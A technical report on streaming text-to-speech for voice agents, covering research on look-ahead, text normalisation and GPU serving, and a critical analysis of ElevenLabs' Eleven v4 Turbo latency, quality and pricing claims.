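Each audio step covers 160 ms. If a clinic's agent is to say "Thursday at ten is free", the model reads "Thursday" and produces 160 ms of sound, then reads "at" and produces another 160 ms. Saying "Thursday" takes longer than 160 ms, so the model is soon reading words before it has finished speaking the earlier ones. After the LLM finishes, the model keeps speaking the words it has received until a separate component predicts that the utterance is over.

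On an Nvidia H800, a data-centre GPU, interleaving cut the time to the first packet of audio from 85.4 ms to 54.4 ms. The RTF rose slightly, from 0.231 to 0.245. The saving in a real call should be larger than 31 ms, because the 85.4 ms is measured only from when the complete text is available. Both latency figures are closer to time to first byte than to time to first audio.

Strict alternation does not account for how long words take to say. "A" and "appointment" may each be one token, so the model has to learn which earlier piece of text each sound belongs to. Liu, Yusuyin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CTC-TTS* that this makes training harder. They use a speech recogniser to match each word to its stretch of the training recording. They then arrange the training data in blocks, each containing phonetic spellings of the current and next words and the audio of the current word only. For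 "Thursday at ten", the first block pairs "Thursday at" with the audio of "Thursday", and the second pairs "at ten" with the audio of "at".

The extra word is the model's look-ahead, the text it has beyond the point it is speaking. Liu and colleagues built two versions. CTC-TTS-L reads both words before it produces audio. CTC-TTS-F reads the text and produces the audio in parallel, so it can begin after the first phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "th" in "Thursday"). They compared both with LLMVox, an earlier model that combines text and audio at a fixed ratio.

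| Model | Text needed before speech starts | First packet (ms) | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMVox | First phoneme | 167 | 2.40% |
| CTC-TTS-F | First phoneme | 159 | 1.80% |
| CTC-TTS-L | Two words | 210 | 1.50% |

Matching the audio to words made CTC-TTS-F more accurate than LLMVox, and CTC-TTS-F was also faster. Waiting for the second word added 51 ms of delay and prevented about one more error in every 330 words. Software that predicts how listeners would rate the naturalness of speech gave all three models the same score, 4.15 out of 5.

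These times apply when the full text is already available. In a call, CTC-TTS-L would also have to wait for the LLM to write the second word, which adds 50 ms if the LLM writes 20 words a second.

The difference in errors was wider when larger versions of the two models imitated unfamiliar speakers, with a WER of 8.02% for CTC-TTS-F and 6.33% for CTC-TTS-L. Twenty listeners rated the naturalness of CTC-TTS-F at 4.16 out of 5 and CTC-TTS-L at 4.23. The margins of error, about 0.06 either way, overlap, so the listeners may not have heard a difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two-word blocks with an older arrangement that gives the model less context, naturalness fell to 3.88 and the WER rose to 20.86%. They think the limited context may be the reason.

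### What a model misses without the next words

The pronunciation of many English words depends on the words that follow. In "They read the form yesterday", "read" rhymes with "bed", and in "They read the form every morning" it rhymes with "seed". A model that has to say "read" before the last words arrive can only guess. Intonation has the same problem, because "Thursday at ten" may be a statement or a question, and the question mark comes at the end.

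In *VoXtream2*, Torgashov, Henter and Skantze (2026) measured the effect by varying how many phonemes their model needed beyond the one it was speaking. They fed it text at 10 words a second to imitate an LLM's output.

| Look-ahead (phonemes) | WER | First packet (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.13% | 56 |
| 2 | 22.89% | 56 |
| 3 | 5.11% | 81 |
| 4 | 3.46% | 146 |
| 5 | 2.66% | 176 |

With one phoneme of look-ahead, more than half the words were wrong. Adding the third phoneme removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors and added only 25 ms of latency. Going from three phonemes to five roughly halved the errors but added 95 ms, almost as much as Twilio allows for the entire TTS stage.

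A faster LLM reduces the trade-off between latency and accuracy. When text arrived at 40 words a second, the same model with three phonemes of look-ahead had a WER of 2.29% and a first packet after 75 ms, both lower than with five phonemes at the slower rate. Text arrived faster than the model could use it, so in practice the model had more than three phonemes to work with. With the complete text from the start, the WER was 1.44%.

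WER measures whether the words are intelligible, so it misses flat or misplaced intonation. Torgashov and colleagues let the model look ahead up to 25 phonemes, when they are available, to improve rhythm and melody, but they do not measure that improvement separately.

A TTS model has the least context for the opening words, which it must generate while the caller waits. In the audiobook text that Casanova and colleagues analysed, each second of speech covered about four tokens. An LLM that writes 20 tokens a second is therefore about 16 tokens ahead after the first second of playback. From then on, a TTS model that generates audio only as fast as the listener needs it would have plenty of context.

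Numbers need even more context. At the start of a sentence, "1984" should be read as "nineteen eighty-four" if the next words are "was a leap year", but as "one thousand nine hundred and eighty-four" if the next word is "patients". Abbreviations such as "St." also depend on context. Converting such text into spoken words is called text normalisation, and most software for it expects a complete sentence.

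*StreamTN* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small language model that does this job for Chinese while the text is still arriving. It sits between the LLM and the TTS model, and a setting determines how many tokens it reads before it releases its first word. The researchers tested it on 1,262 examples with dates, phone numbers, amounts, units and formulas, using an LLM that wrote about 20 tokens a second. They scored the output character by character, with 1 as a perfect match.

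| Tokens read first | Score | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 121 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 213 |
| 8 | 0.907 | 394 |
| 16 | 0.924 | 756 |
| Whole text | 0.964 | Not given |

Li and colleagues chose a delay of four tokens, beyond which each further improvement requires a much longer wait. Even with this setting, 213 ms pass before the TTS model receives anything. Most of that time is spent waiting for the LLM, so a faster LLM would shorten it. The score at this setting was 0.967 for times of day and 0.918 for phone numbers. The results are for Chinese only, and the best delay for English could be different.

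### Less computation for each piece of sound

Developers can also speed up a model by reducing the work it does per frame, however much text it has. The dots.tts model uses frames of continuous values instead of tokens, and it creates each 160 ms piece by refining random noise in steps. The full version runs its refining network 20 times per piece, but Lian and colleagues trained a copy to reach nearly the same result in two to four passes.

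| Passes per piece | Average WER | Similarity to target voice (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.95% | 79.2 |
| 4 | 2.94% | 78.2 |
| 3 | 3.21% | 78.1 |
| 2 | 3.43% | 77.0 |

The averages cover English, ordinary Chinese and a set of difficult Chinese sentences. Cutting the passes from 20 to four left the error rate unchanged and lowered similarity by one point. Cutting them further to two raised the error rate by about a sixth. The 54.4 ms first packet comes from the four-pass version.

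The four-pass version may have lost some emotional range, which the error rate does not measure. In a separate test on emotional passages, a Google AI model preferred the 20-pass version of dots.tts to an OpenAI speech model 63.9% of the time, and the four-pass version 59.8% of the time. Overall, the two rates were nearly equal, at 47.6% and 47.9%. One AI judge is weak evidence for a four-point difference, but a developer choosing a model for upset callers would want to listen to both versions.

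Another way to save work is to predict several frames at once. *TigerTTS* (Kong, 2026) describes a system from Wiz Holdings in which each frame lasts 20 ms. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, the paper reports an RTF of 0.086 when the model predicts one frame per step, 0.050 with three, 0.043 with five and 0.040 with seven. Quality fell with each increase, though the paper only ranks the settings and gives no scores. The default is three frames, which gives most of the speed-up.

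### A small model for the opening half-second

TigerTTS also uses two models of different sizes. The smaller one, with 28.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), estimates how long each phoneme should last and drafts the whole utterance in one parallel pass. The larger one, with 145.7 million, produces the final version from start to end, using the draft as a guide. Because the draft fixes the order and length of the sounds, the larger model is less likely to skip or repeat words.

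In the system's Fast mode, the small model generates the first 500 ms of audio by itself, at an RTF of 0.03, which Kong estimates at about 15 ms of GPU time. While that audio plays, the larger model continues from the drafted frames, using them as its history. Both models use the same frame format and the same description of the speaker's voice. A short round of extra training teaches the larger model to continue from a draft instead of from its own output.

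At its usual RTF of 0.05, the full TigerTTS system would need about 25 ms to generate the same half-second of audio, so Fast mode saves only about 10 ms. The method would help far more with a slow main model. Kong measured an RTF of 0.8 for the open model CosyVoice 2, so half a second of audio takes 400 ms. A small model for the opening could spare the listener nearly all of that wait.

Fast mode does not shorten the wait for the LLM, because the small model needs the full text of the utterance before it can draft the speech. Kong also publishes no listening test of the mode. The paper describes parallel models like this one, which produces the first speech the caller hears in Fast mode, as quick and reliable but prone to flat, over-smoothed speech.

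In its default mode, TigerTTS scored better than CosyVoice 2 on two English test sets. On a standard set of audiobook sentences, its WER was 2.22% against 2.47%, and its predicted naturalness was 4.36 against 3.96. On the second set, its WER was 1.67% against 2.57%. Kong took CosyVoice 2's scores from that model's own paper. With another team's speech recogniser, CosyVoice 2's WER on the second set was 3.09%, so Kong treats the ranking as only indicative.

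Published RTFs must also be compared carefully, because they depend on the software and hardware as well as the model. Kong measured an RTF of 2.4 for the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS, which is too slow for live speech. Casanova and colleagues ran the larger version on an older GPU, and their timings work out to an RTF of about 0.25. They had optimised the software that runs the model, which probably explains most of the tenfold difference. A company that runs its own servers can therefore lower its RTF without changing the model.

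### Many callers on one GPU

All the speeds so far were measured on a GPU handling one to four streams. A commercial service has to answer many callers at once, and their requests compete for the same processor. *VOXSERVE* (Kamahori, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, also called VoxServe, which relies on only a minority of the pieces of audio being urgent.

The system delivers audio in chunks. The caller hears silence until the first chunk arrives, so that one is always urgent. Each later chunk has to arrive before the audio already delivered runs out. If *t*₁ is the moment the first chunk arrives, *t*ᵢ₊₁ the moment chunk *i* + 1 arrives and *C*ₖ the playing time of chunk *k*, then uninterrupted speech requires, for every *i* from 1 up,

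*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*₁ ≤ *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ᵢ

Kamahori and colleagues ran Qwen3-TTS with chunks of ten frames, or 0.8 seconds. The second chunk must therefore arrive within 0.8 seconds of the first, the third within 1.6 seconds and the fourth within 2.4. A chunk that arrives early leaves more time for the ones after it. But having a chunk ready half a second before its deadline doesn't help the listener, and the GPU could have used that time to generate speech for another listener.

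VoxServe divides the GPU accordingly. On an Nvidia H100, 100 of the 132 processing units predict frames and 32 decode finished chunks into sound. Ordinary chunks wait until at least eight are ready, since decoding them together is more efficient. A first chunk, or one within 100 ms of its deadline, does not wait and can use the whole GPU. In one measurement, a single chunk took 1.9 ms to decode on the whole GPU and 5.0 ms on 24 units. A batch of 16 took 10 ms and 49 ms respectively. The average reply had about ten chunks, so roughly nine in ten chunks could be decoded more slowly without the listener noticing.

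The main experiment used 4,837 audiobook sentences, averaging 7.8 seconds of speech. Requests arrived at random intervals, and the researchers raised the rate in steps of two requests per second. They counted a request as successful if its first chunk arrived within 200 ms and its playback never stalled. They defined a system's capacity as the highest rate at which at least 90% of requests succeeded.

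On one H100, VoxServe handled 48 requests a second, which means about 370 replies were playing at any moment. SGLang-Omni, the best existing system, handled 32 requests a second. When the researchers required 99% of requests to succeed, VoxServe's capacity fell to 44. The best competitor under that requirement, an engine from Nari Labs, handled 18, and SGLang-Omni handled 12.

Much of VoxServe's speed comes from ordinary software engineering. A basic version that alternated between predicting and decoding could handle 12 requests a second, and the full system could handle 48. Faster code for the decoder and the frame predictor accounted for half of that increase. To measure the effect of scheduling alone, the researchers gave a conventional design the same fast code and the same rule for admitting new requests, and it reached 38. Dividing the GPU and sorting chunks by urgency therefore raised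 capacity by about a quarter.

The 200 ms target is generous for one stage of a voice agent. Kamahori and colleagues based it partly on the ten-language study of turn-taking, in which 200 ms was roughly the whole gap between speakers. Their measure, like time to first byte, does not include any silence at the start of the audio.

Performance can drop sharply once a server passes its limit. Nari Labs' engine met the target for at least 95% of requests at 22 a second, but for no more than 32% at 26. VoxServe has a similar weakness. It briefly holds back new requests to protect calls in progress. At 52 requests a second, just above its capacity, it completed only 15. With a simpler rule that admits every request as it arrives, it completed 48 at that load, but callers waited longer for the first sound. The researchers recommend the simpler rule for operators who cannot redirect excess traffic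 elsewhere.

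## September 2026: the release of Eleven v4 Turbo and its latency claims

On 28 September 2026, ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 and a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. Developers could use both that day through the company's API, ElevenAgents (its platform for building voice agents) and ElevenCreative (its product for media work). The full model suits audiobooks, advertisements and game characters, where delivery matters more than how soon speech begins, while Turbo is for live conversation. The company's co-founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski, suggest using Turbo for a healthcare agent that sounds reassuring and pronounces medical terms correctly, or a fast-talking game agent that uses slang. Both models support more than 90 languages, up from 32 for Flash v2.5.

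The founders present v4 Turbo as the end of the choice between a fast voice and an expressive one. They write that many customers had settled for competent but monotone agents that seem robotic to a flustered caller. Five months earlier, in April 2026, ElevenLabs' developer guide *Understanding latency* still described that choice as permanent. It explained that Flash models are smaller and use "more aggressive approximations", while Eleven v3 gets its quality from extra computation, so nobody could have v3's quality at Flash's speed.

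### What the 100 ms and 150 ms figures count

ElevenLabs reports a median inference latency of about 100 ms for v4 Turbo and a median time to first speech of about 150 ms. *Latency optimization*, a more recent ElevenLabs guide, confirms that the 100 ms excludes time spent on the network and in the developer's application. It is therefore not a time to first byte, and a developer who times requests from their own server should expect the first data to take longer than 100 ms, even if the model performs as advertised.

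The 150 ms figure is closer to what a caller experiences, but the cause of the 50 ms difference is unknown. It could be silence at the start of the audio, network delay, or both. The image file for ElevenLabs' latency chart is named "Latency-with-silence", which suggests that silence accounts for at least part of the difference.

Typical values for opening silence and network time would not both fit into 50 ms. Silence made up 28% of the time to first audio across Coval's board, according to Coval and Gradium, and 28% of 150 ms is 42 ms. ElevenLabs puts a round trip over the public internet at 20 to 200 ms, plus a few milliseconds for the server to check and schedule the request. Together, silence and network time come to at least 62 ms. So if both medians describe the same kind of request, either v4 Turbo opens with less silence than most models, or ElevenLabs tested it from very close to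 its servers, or the 150 ms figure excludes network time.

If the 150 ms includes network travel, a nearby customer can expect a delay of about 150 ms. If it doesn't, adding ElevenLabs' own range for network travel brings the total to between 170 and 350 ms.

The time to first speech also ends earlier than what ElevenLabs defines as time to first audio, which runs until sound plays on the user's device. Most audio players buffer a little sound before they start, in case the stream slows down, and a 500 ms buffer is common. In a web app with such a player, the user would wait about 650 ms for v4 Turbo's first word. The developer can shorten the buffer, at some risk of stuttering. Phone systems normally use much smaller buffers, and Twilio allows 30 ms for the outgoing one.

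ElevenLabs's inference figure for Flash comes with conditions that probably apply to v4 Turbo too. The figure is for short texts under normal load, and it rises with longer texts, busy servers, and some voices. Professional Voice Clones, the company's more elaborate copies of real voices, are slower than its default voices or its quick "instant" clones. A business that has paid for a professional clone of its spokesperson's voice may therefore not get the advertised speed.

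Both advertised figures are medians, so they do not show how long the slowest replies take to start. On Coval's board in early September, the 95th-percentile latency was about 1.2 times the median for both Flash v2.5 and v3 Conversational. If v4 Turbo has a similar ratio, one reply in twenty would take longer than about 185 ms to start, which would be quite consistent. That is only a guess from older models, and latency could easily vary more on a new service with fast-growing traffic.

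### Outside measurements

There is little independent evidence on v4 Turbo's latency. Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, a live comparison, includes the model in its chart of time to first audio. However, for v4 Turbo and three other ElevenLabs models, the chart used only four days of tests instead of the usual seven. That is about 48 requests, which is enough for a rough average, but only two or three of them fall in the slowest 5%.

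An average well above 150 ms on that chart would not necessarily contradict ElevenLabs. The Artificial Analysis headline figure is a mean, not a median. The firm also tests longer texts than a phone agent usually starts with; half of its prompts have at least 180 characters, while "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" has 38. The firm does not state where its test machine is, and distance alone can add more than 100 ms.

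The results from the other two main testers predate the model. Gradium (2026) copied Coval's results on 8 and 10 September, and Vapi timed ElevenLabs' models in June. No known independent test of v4 Turbo gives median and P95 latency along with the region and text length, so the 150 ms figure remains ElevenLabs' own claim.

Flash v2.5's results can help estimate what such a test would find. ElevenLabs now lists the same median inference latency for Flash and v4 Turbo, about 100 ms. Coval measured 185 ms from the request to Flash's first audible speech, so the network, the server's other work and any opening silence took about 85 ms. If v4 Turbo has the same overhead, it would also take about 185 ms. To reach 150 ms on Coval's board, it would need to cut that overhead to 50 ms, for example by starting its audio without silence, as Gradium's retrained model does.

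### The chart of rivals

In ElevenLabs' chart, v4 Turbo is the fastest at 150 ms, and the other models range from 262 to 814 ms. But on Coval's board 20 days before the release, eight models had medians below 262 ms, and three of those were below 150 ms. This table shows the six fastest and, for comparison, v3 Conversational. All the times are to the first audible speech, over a connection that was already open.

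| Model | Median (ms) | P95 (ms) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxions vui | 51 | 96 | 5.3% |
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 | 111 | 5.3% |
| Palabra TTS v1 | 103 | 144 | 5.7% |
| Inworld TTS 2 | 170 | 230 | 4.5% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 | 225 | 6.5% |
| Gradium TTS | 214 | 346 | 4.9% |
| ElevenLabs v3 Conversational | 320 | 393 | 4.3% |

The top three each had a P95 below 150 ms, so at least 95% of their replies started sooner than the median ElevenLabs claims for v4 Turbo. Taken at face value, that 150 ms median would have put v4 Turbo fourth on this leaderboard, 20 ms ahead of Inworld TTS 2.

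The chart and the board can both be accurate. ElevenLabs may have compared v4 Turbo only with models it considers close competitors on quality, leaving out the small, very fast ones. It may also have run the test near its own servers and far from its rivals'. It is less likely that test conditions slowed every model, because v4 Turbo's own result leaves only 50 ms for everything besides inference. In any of these cases, "fastest" applies only to the models in the chart.

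v4 Turbo doesn't have the lowest advertised inference time either. Palabra advertises 35 ms, about a third of ElevenLabs' 100 ms. Nvidia advertises 78 ms to the first byte for Magpie TTS, which customers run on their own servers, and 110 ms with 64 simultaneous streams on an H100 GPU. All these figures come from the sellers, and a first byte may contain no sound. But Magpie's 78 ms is also close to the full delay for a customer's agent, because the agent and the speech model can run in the same building. With a cloud service, the network round trip to the provider adds to the delay.

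The faster models are not necessarily better for phone calls. The three that beat 150 ms had somewhat higher word error rates on Coval's leaderboard than v3 Conversational, and speed doesn't measure how pleasant they sound. But buyers who cared only about how soon speech starts had several faster options than v4 Turbo before ElevenLabs released it.

### Compared with Flash v2.5 and Turbo v2.5

ElevenLabs' newer guide lists an inference latency of about 100 ms for both v4 Turbo and Flash v2.5, so v4 Turbo has no advertised lead over Flash. ElevenLabs long advertised Flash at 75 ms, and it may have since rounded up, measured again under heavier load, or changed what it counts. Comparing v4 Turbo's launch figure with Flash's old one would make the new model look slower than its predecessor.

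The same guide lists expected times to first byte for Flash over a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open in both directions. Developers can expect 100 to 150 ms in North America, Europe and South East Asia, and 150 to 200 ms in South Asia and North East Asia. The lower end of the first range can't be right if inference alone takes 100 ms, so this part of the guide probably dates from when the inference figure was 75 ms.

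The guide has no such list for v4 Turbo. If the two models are equally fast and run in the same places, a developer in India or Japan should expect to wait at least 150 ms for v4 Turbo's first data, and any silence at the start of the audio would delay the speech further. Because ElevenLabs sends each request to its nearest servers, a test run in San Francisco would be of little use to that developer. ElevenLabs advises customers to measure latency from where their application runs.

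The voice-agent platform Bolna gives advice that seems to contradict ElevenLabs' claims. In its documentation, Bolna repeats the 100 ms figure for v4 Turbo and recommends the model when expressiveness is the priority, but says the two-year-old Turbo v2.5 "remains the lower-latency option". It publishes no measurements to support this. Bolna is also inconsistent about the older models, describing Turbo v2.5 as having the lowest latency of any ElevenLabs model but telling developers to use Flash v2.5 when they need the "absolute lowest" time to first audio.

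Outside measurements of Turbo v2.5 cast doubt on Bolna's advice. Vapi's and Gradium's tests both put its median latency above 250 ms, and Gradium's *Time to First Audio* gives a P95 of 278 ms. Neither test counted silence at the start, so a listener may have waited longer. Turbo v2.5 would be the faster model only if v4 Turbo took more than about 250 ms in practice, at least 100 ms longer than ElevenLabs claims.

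That could happen on a particular platform, for example if it reaches v4 Turbo through a more distant server. A simpler explanation is that Bolna first wrote the advice about v3, which was slower than Turbo v2.5, and later added v4 Turbo to the same answer. A Bolna customer can check by running the same short reply through both models a few dozen times. Without such a test, the advice is not a good reason to stay with Turbo v2.5.

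### What a caller would gain

The time v4 Turbo cuts from a call's silences depends on the voice it replaces. In Twilio's latency budget, the stages other than the voice take 1,015 ms. If a developer replaces a voice that takes 300 ms to start with one that takes 150 ms, the caller's wait falls from 1,315 to 1,165 ms, or 11%. Without the trip between the caller's phone and the agent's servers, the wait falls from 1,085 to 935 ms, or 14%.

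This table repeats the first calculation for several real voices. The delays are Coval's medians from 8 September, except the 150 ms for v4 Turbo, which is ElevenLabs' claim.

| Voice replaced | Its delay (ms) | Total wait before (ms) | Change with v4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 | 1,090 | 75 ms longer (7%) |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 | 1,200 | 35 ms shorter (3%) |
| ElevenLabs v3 Conversational | 320 | 1,335 | 170 ms shorter (13%) |
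| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 | 1,455 | 290 ms shorter (20%) |

If ElevenLabs' 150 ms figure excludes network time, every saving shrinks by at least 20 ms, and the 35 ms gain over Flash could disappear. Few callers would notice 35 ms anyway, so for developers who already use Flash, voice quality would have to justify switching. Speed is a much stronger reason to switch for users of v3 Conversational, who would save 170 ms a turn if ElevenLabs' figure holds up.

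The same saving matters more when the rest of the system is faster. In a guide to low-latency speech, Gradium (2026) gives typical ranges of 100 to 300 ms for finishing the transcript, 200 to 500 ms for the LLM's first token and 20 to 100 ms for the network. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 610 ms. A 300 ms voice brings the total to 910 ms and a 150 ms voice to 760 ms, a cut of 16%. Gradium recommends staying under 800 ms, which only the faster voice does in this example. But Gradium cites no experiment for that threshold, and because it sells speech models, it has a reason to stress the part of the delay that they can reduce.

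A developer can use the saved time to improve the agent instead of shortening the caller's wait. In an announcement carried by CIO Dive, Coval's founder, Brooke Hopkins, argues that a very fast voice leaves more time for every other component. The 150 ms from the first example could allow for a larger LLM that makes fewer mistakes, or a longer silence timer so that the agent interrupts fewer people mid-sentence. For an agent that books medical appointments, either may matter more than a slightly quicker answer.

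### "Faster than the average pause"

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 Turbo, with its 100 ms of inference, can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. The arithmetic is right if "average" means the 208 ms mean from the ten-language study, since both 100 ms and 150 ms are shorter. But the same study's median gap was 100 ms, equal to the inference time, and the most common gap was zero.

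The larger problem is that the comparison uses two different intervals. The human pause runs from one person's last sound to the other's first. By then the second person has understood the question, decided what to answer and begun to speak. The model's 100 ms starts only when it receives the text of the answer. The comparable human interval would be the time between having the words ready and starting to say them.

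Measured the same way as the human pause, an agent with v4 Turbo would take 1,165 ms on Twilio's budget, more than five times the human mean. Hopkins uses a more generous figure of about 400 ms for human responses, but the agent would still take nearly three times as long. A faster voice model cannot close this gap, because the other stages would need 1,015 ms even if v4 Turbo took no time. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists ElevenLabs' own complete agent, Eleven Realtime v1 Max, at 0.57 seconds to its first audio, also well over twice the human mean.

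An agent can come closer to human timing by preparing its answer early, as people do. If it correctly predicts the end of the caller's question and has the text of its reply ready at that moment, the waits for speech recognition and the LLM can be removed from Twilio's latency budget. That leaves about 290 ms for the phone network, buffers and hops between services. Adding v4 Turbo's 150 ms brings the total to about 440 ms, which is still about twice the human mean.

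The agent could also turn the prepared reply into audio before the caller finishes speaking. The voice model's latency would then hardly matter, and a slower, more expressive model could answer just as quickly. But whenever the prediction was wrong, the agent would have to discard the audio and start again, and the caller would have to wait for the voice model.

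## What Eleven v4 Turbo gives up for speed

ElevenLabs' headline quality results are for Eleven v4, not v4 Turbo. No known listening test compares the two models, so it is unclear how much quality, if any, v4 Turbo loses by being faster. Its limits on manual control are better documented and matter most to developers used to ElevenLabs' older fast models.

### Results for v4

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Artificial Analysis ranks v4 first, and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. In their chart, v4 wins 65% to 81% of head-to-head comparisons. They report none of these figures for v4 Turbo, writing only that it brings the same technology to agents, that both models can sound emotive instead of mechanical, and that audio fidelity is higher "across the board".

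v4 Turbo can't inherit v4's ranking. Artificial Analysis collects votes for each model separately, and even an updated version of a rated model starts with none of the old version's votes. The difference between two versions of a product can matter a lot to a buyer. 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026), from a Chinese news site, describes a similar pair that Alibaba released on 20 July. The Flash version was for live conversation and delivered its first audio in about 300 ms, while the Plus version was for high-quality recordings. It was Plus that took first place at Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1,237.

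The model in first place also changes often. Speechify's Simba 3.2 was first on 2 August and Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 on 8 September, so v4 was at least the fourth leader in ten weeks. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on two more contenders five days before v4 came out.

"Ranked #1 by Artificial Analysis" could refer to either of the firm's arenas, which can have different leaders. Alibaba's next model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, led the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*. That score isn't comparable to Sonic 3.6's 1,282 because each arena has its own 1,000-point reference model.

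The first-place model's lead is usually small. In an Artificial Analysis leaderboard snapshot that predates v4, 24 points separated the first model from the fifth. By the Elo formula, listeners would prefer the first to the fifth in about 53% of comparisons.

ElevenLabs' own figures imply much larger gaps. A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 108 points, and 81% to about 252. Perhaps v4 is that far ahead, or ElevenLabs' test may have included rivals well below the top of the leaderboard. If v4 beat Sonic 3.6 in 65% of comparisons, it should have an arena rating of around 1,390.

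The listeners may also have judged only expressiveness rather than overall quality, since the chart's image file has "Expressiveness-chart" in its name. A model that excels at following emotional directions would do well in such a test, especially with dramatic texts. Its advantage might be smaller on "Your appointment is on Thursday at ten", which is closer to what most phone agents say. The founders don't describe the listeners, texts or voices alongside the win rates, so the figures are weak evidence about customer service calls, even for v4.

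### How much quality v4 Turbo might lose

In two earlier generations, listeners didn't rate ElevenLabs' faster model noticeably lower than its slower one. Turbo v2.5 had almost the same rating as Multilingual v2, and v3 Conversational was ahead of Eleven v3. That lead doesn't seem to come from a temporary dip in Eleven v3's rating, which was 1,176 in Artificial Analysis' *Eleven v3 Quality ELO, Speed & Price Analysis* and 1,173 in August. When v3 Conversational fell to 1,210 in September, it was still at least 34 points above both of those ratings, enough to win about 55% of comparisons.

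These precedents make a large loss of quality in v4 Turbo less likely, but they don't rule it out. ElevenLabs released Turbo v2.5 almost a year after Multilingual v2, so general progress may have hidden any quality lost to speed. Arena clips also don't reproduce a phone call, where the model may have to start speaking before the LLM has finished the sentence, which makes errors more likely. A fast model could therefore match a slow one in the arena and still sound worse on the phone.

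Artificial Analysis already includes v4 Turbo in its speed chart. If it also rates v4 and v4 Turbo in the same arena, a developer can convert the difference between their ratings into a win rate. For example, a 50-point lead for v4 would mean that listeners prefer it in 57% of comparisons. If each rating has a margin of error of 11 points either way, as Flash v2.5's did in August, the margin on the difference is about 16 points, so a smaller lead could be due to chance.

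The Controlled Voice Arena would be the better place to look, since the gap there could not come from a difference in voices.

A business could also compare the models directly by having both speak the same few dozen replies from its own call transcripts in the same voice. v4 would receive each reply whole, while v4 Turbo would receive it piece by piece, at the speed the LLM writes. Listeners would then choose the recording they prefer without knowing which model produced it. With 100 independent votes, the margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious loss of quality. Detecting a preference as slight as 53% would take more than 1,000 votes.

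A preference test may not catch misread numbers, so the comparison should also count errors. Artificial Analysis's pronunciation test has separate scores for four kinds of difficulty. Developers of phone agents would care most about the score for exact sequences, such as email addresses, because a caller can't use a booking code with one wrong character.

Reading numbers correctly can conflict with speed. ElevenLabs warns in its model overview that Flash v2.5 may read phone numbers, dates and amounts of money unclearly. Flash skips text normalisation by default to save time, but developers can switch it on or have the LLM write numbers out as words. ElevenLabs gives no such warning for v4 Turbo, but that doesn't prove it reads numbers well. Artificial Analysis tests each model with its default setting, so a pronunciation score for v4 Turbo would show how it performs without any changes by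 developers.

### Features and price

According to ElevenLabs' model overview, v4 Turbo keeps most of v4's features. The information in this table comes from that overview, except for the launch prices, which applied for two weeks.

| | Eleven v4 | Eleven v4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Audio tags | Yes | Yes |
| Voice cloning | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| Several speakers in one scene | Yes | Not listed |
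| Longest text per request | 10,000 characters (about 10 minutes) | No limit listed |
| Launch price per million characters | $22 | $11 |

The two feature differences hardly affect a phone agent, which normally has one voice and speaks for a few seconds at a time. They matter more for an audiobook or a game with several characters talking to one another. ElevenLabs also promises that v4 will keep a voice consistent through long texts, but it promises only "high-fidelity voice cloning" for v4 Turbo.

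The Turkish technology site Webrazzi reports in *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) that v4 can clone a voice from a 10-second recording. According to Staniszewski and Dabkowski, a voice recorded in one language can now speak the other supported languages with a native accent, without drifting back towards its original one. If v4 Turbo does this as well as v4, a company could use the same voice on its support lines in Spain, Japan and Brazil.

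ElevenLabs lists the same 91 languages for both models. The additions since the v3 models include Amharic, Lao, Shona and Zulu, but Irish, Yoruba and Chichewa are no longer listed. ElevenLabs introduces the new list with "including", so v4 Turbo may still speak them, but a business that serves callers in those languages should check before it replaces v3 Conversational. Bolna's customers gain no extra languages by upgrading, because it supports only 74 with either v4 Turbo or v3 Conversational.

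The price of v4 Turbo after the launch offer is less clear. ElevenLabs now gives a general rate of one credit per character for text to speech. Its older fast models cost half a credit, and ElevenLabs still advertises Flash v2.5 as 50% cheaper per character in its overview. The entry for v4 Turbo mentions no such discount, which suggests that it costs the full rate. But v4 Turbo cost half as much as v4 during the launch offer, and ElevenLabs may have kept that ratio.

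In August, Artificial Analysis listed ElevenLabs' full-rate models at $100 per million characters and its half-rate models at $50. If those prices still hold, v4 Turbo costs between $50 and $100 per million characters. Artificial Analysis assumes about 825 characters per minute of speech, so a minute would cost 4 to 8 cents. For a five-minute call in which the agent speaks half the time, the voice would cost 10 to 21 cents. The same call cost about 2 cents at the launch price, so developers who budgeted during those two weeks would need to redo their estimates. Inworld's Realtime TTS-2 would cost about 4 cents for the call at its August price.

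Audio tags are part of the text developers send, so they probably count towards the bill too. One of the founders' examples, "[said angrily in French accent]", is 31 characters long, nearly as long as many sentences a phone agent speaks.

### Less manual control

According to Bolna, v4 Turbo ignores three settings that work on the older fast models: speaking speed, style (how strongly the voice exaggerates the original speaker's manner) and similarity (how closely it follows the original voice). The stability setting, which controls how much the delivery varies, still works, but v4 Turbo rounds it to the nearest of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0.

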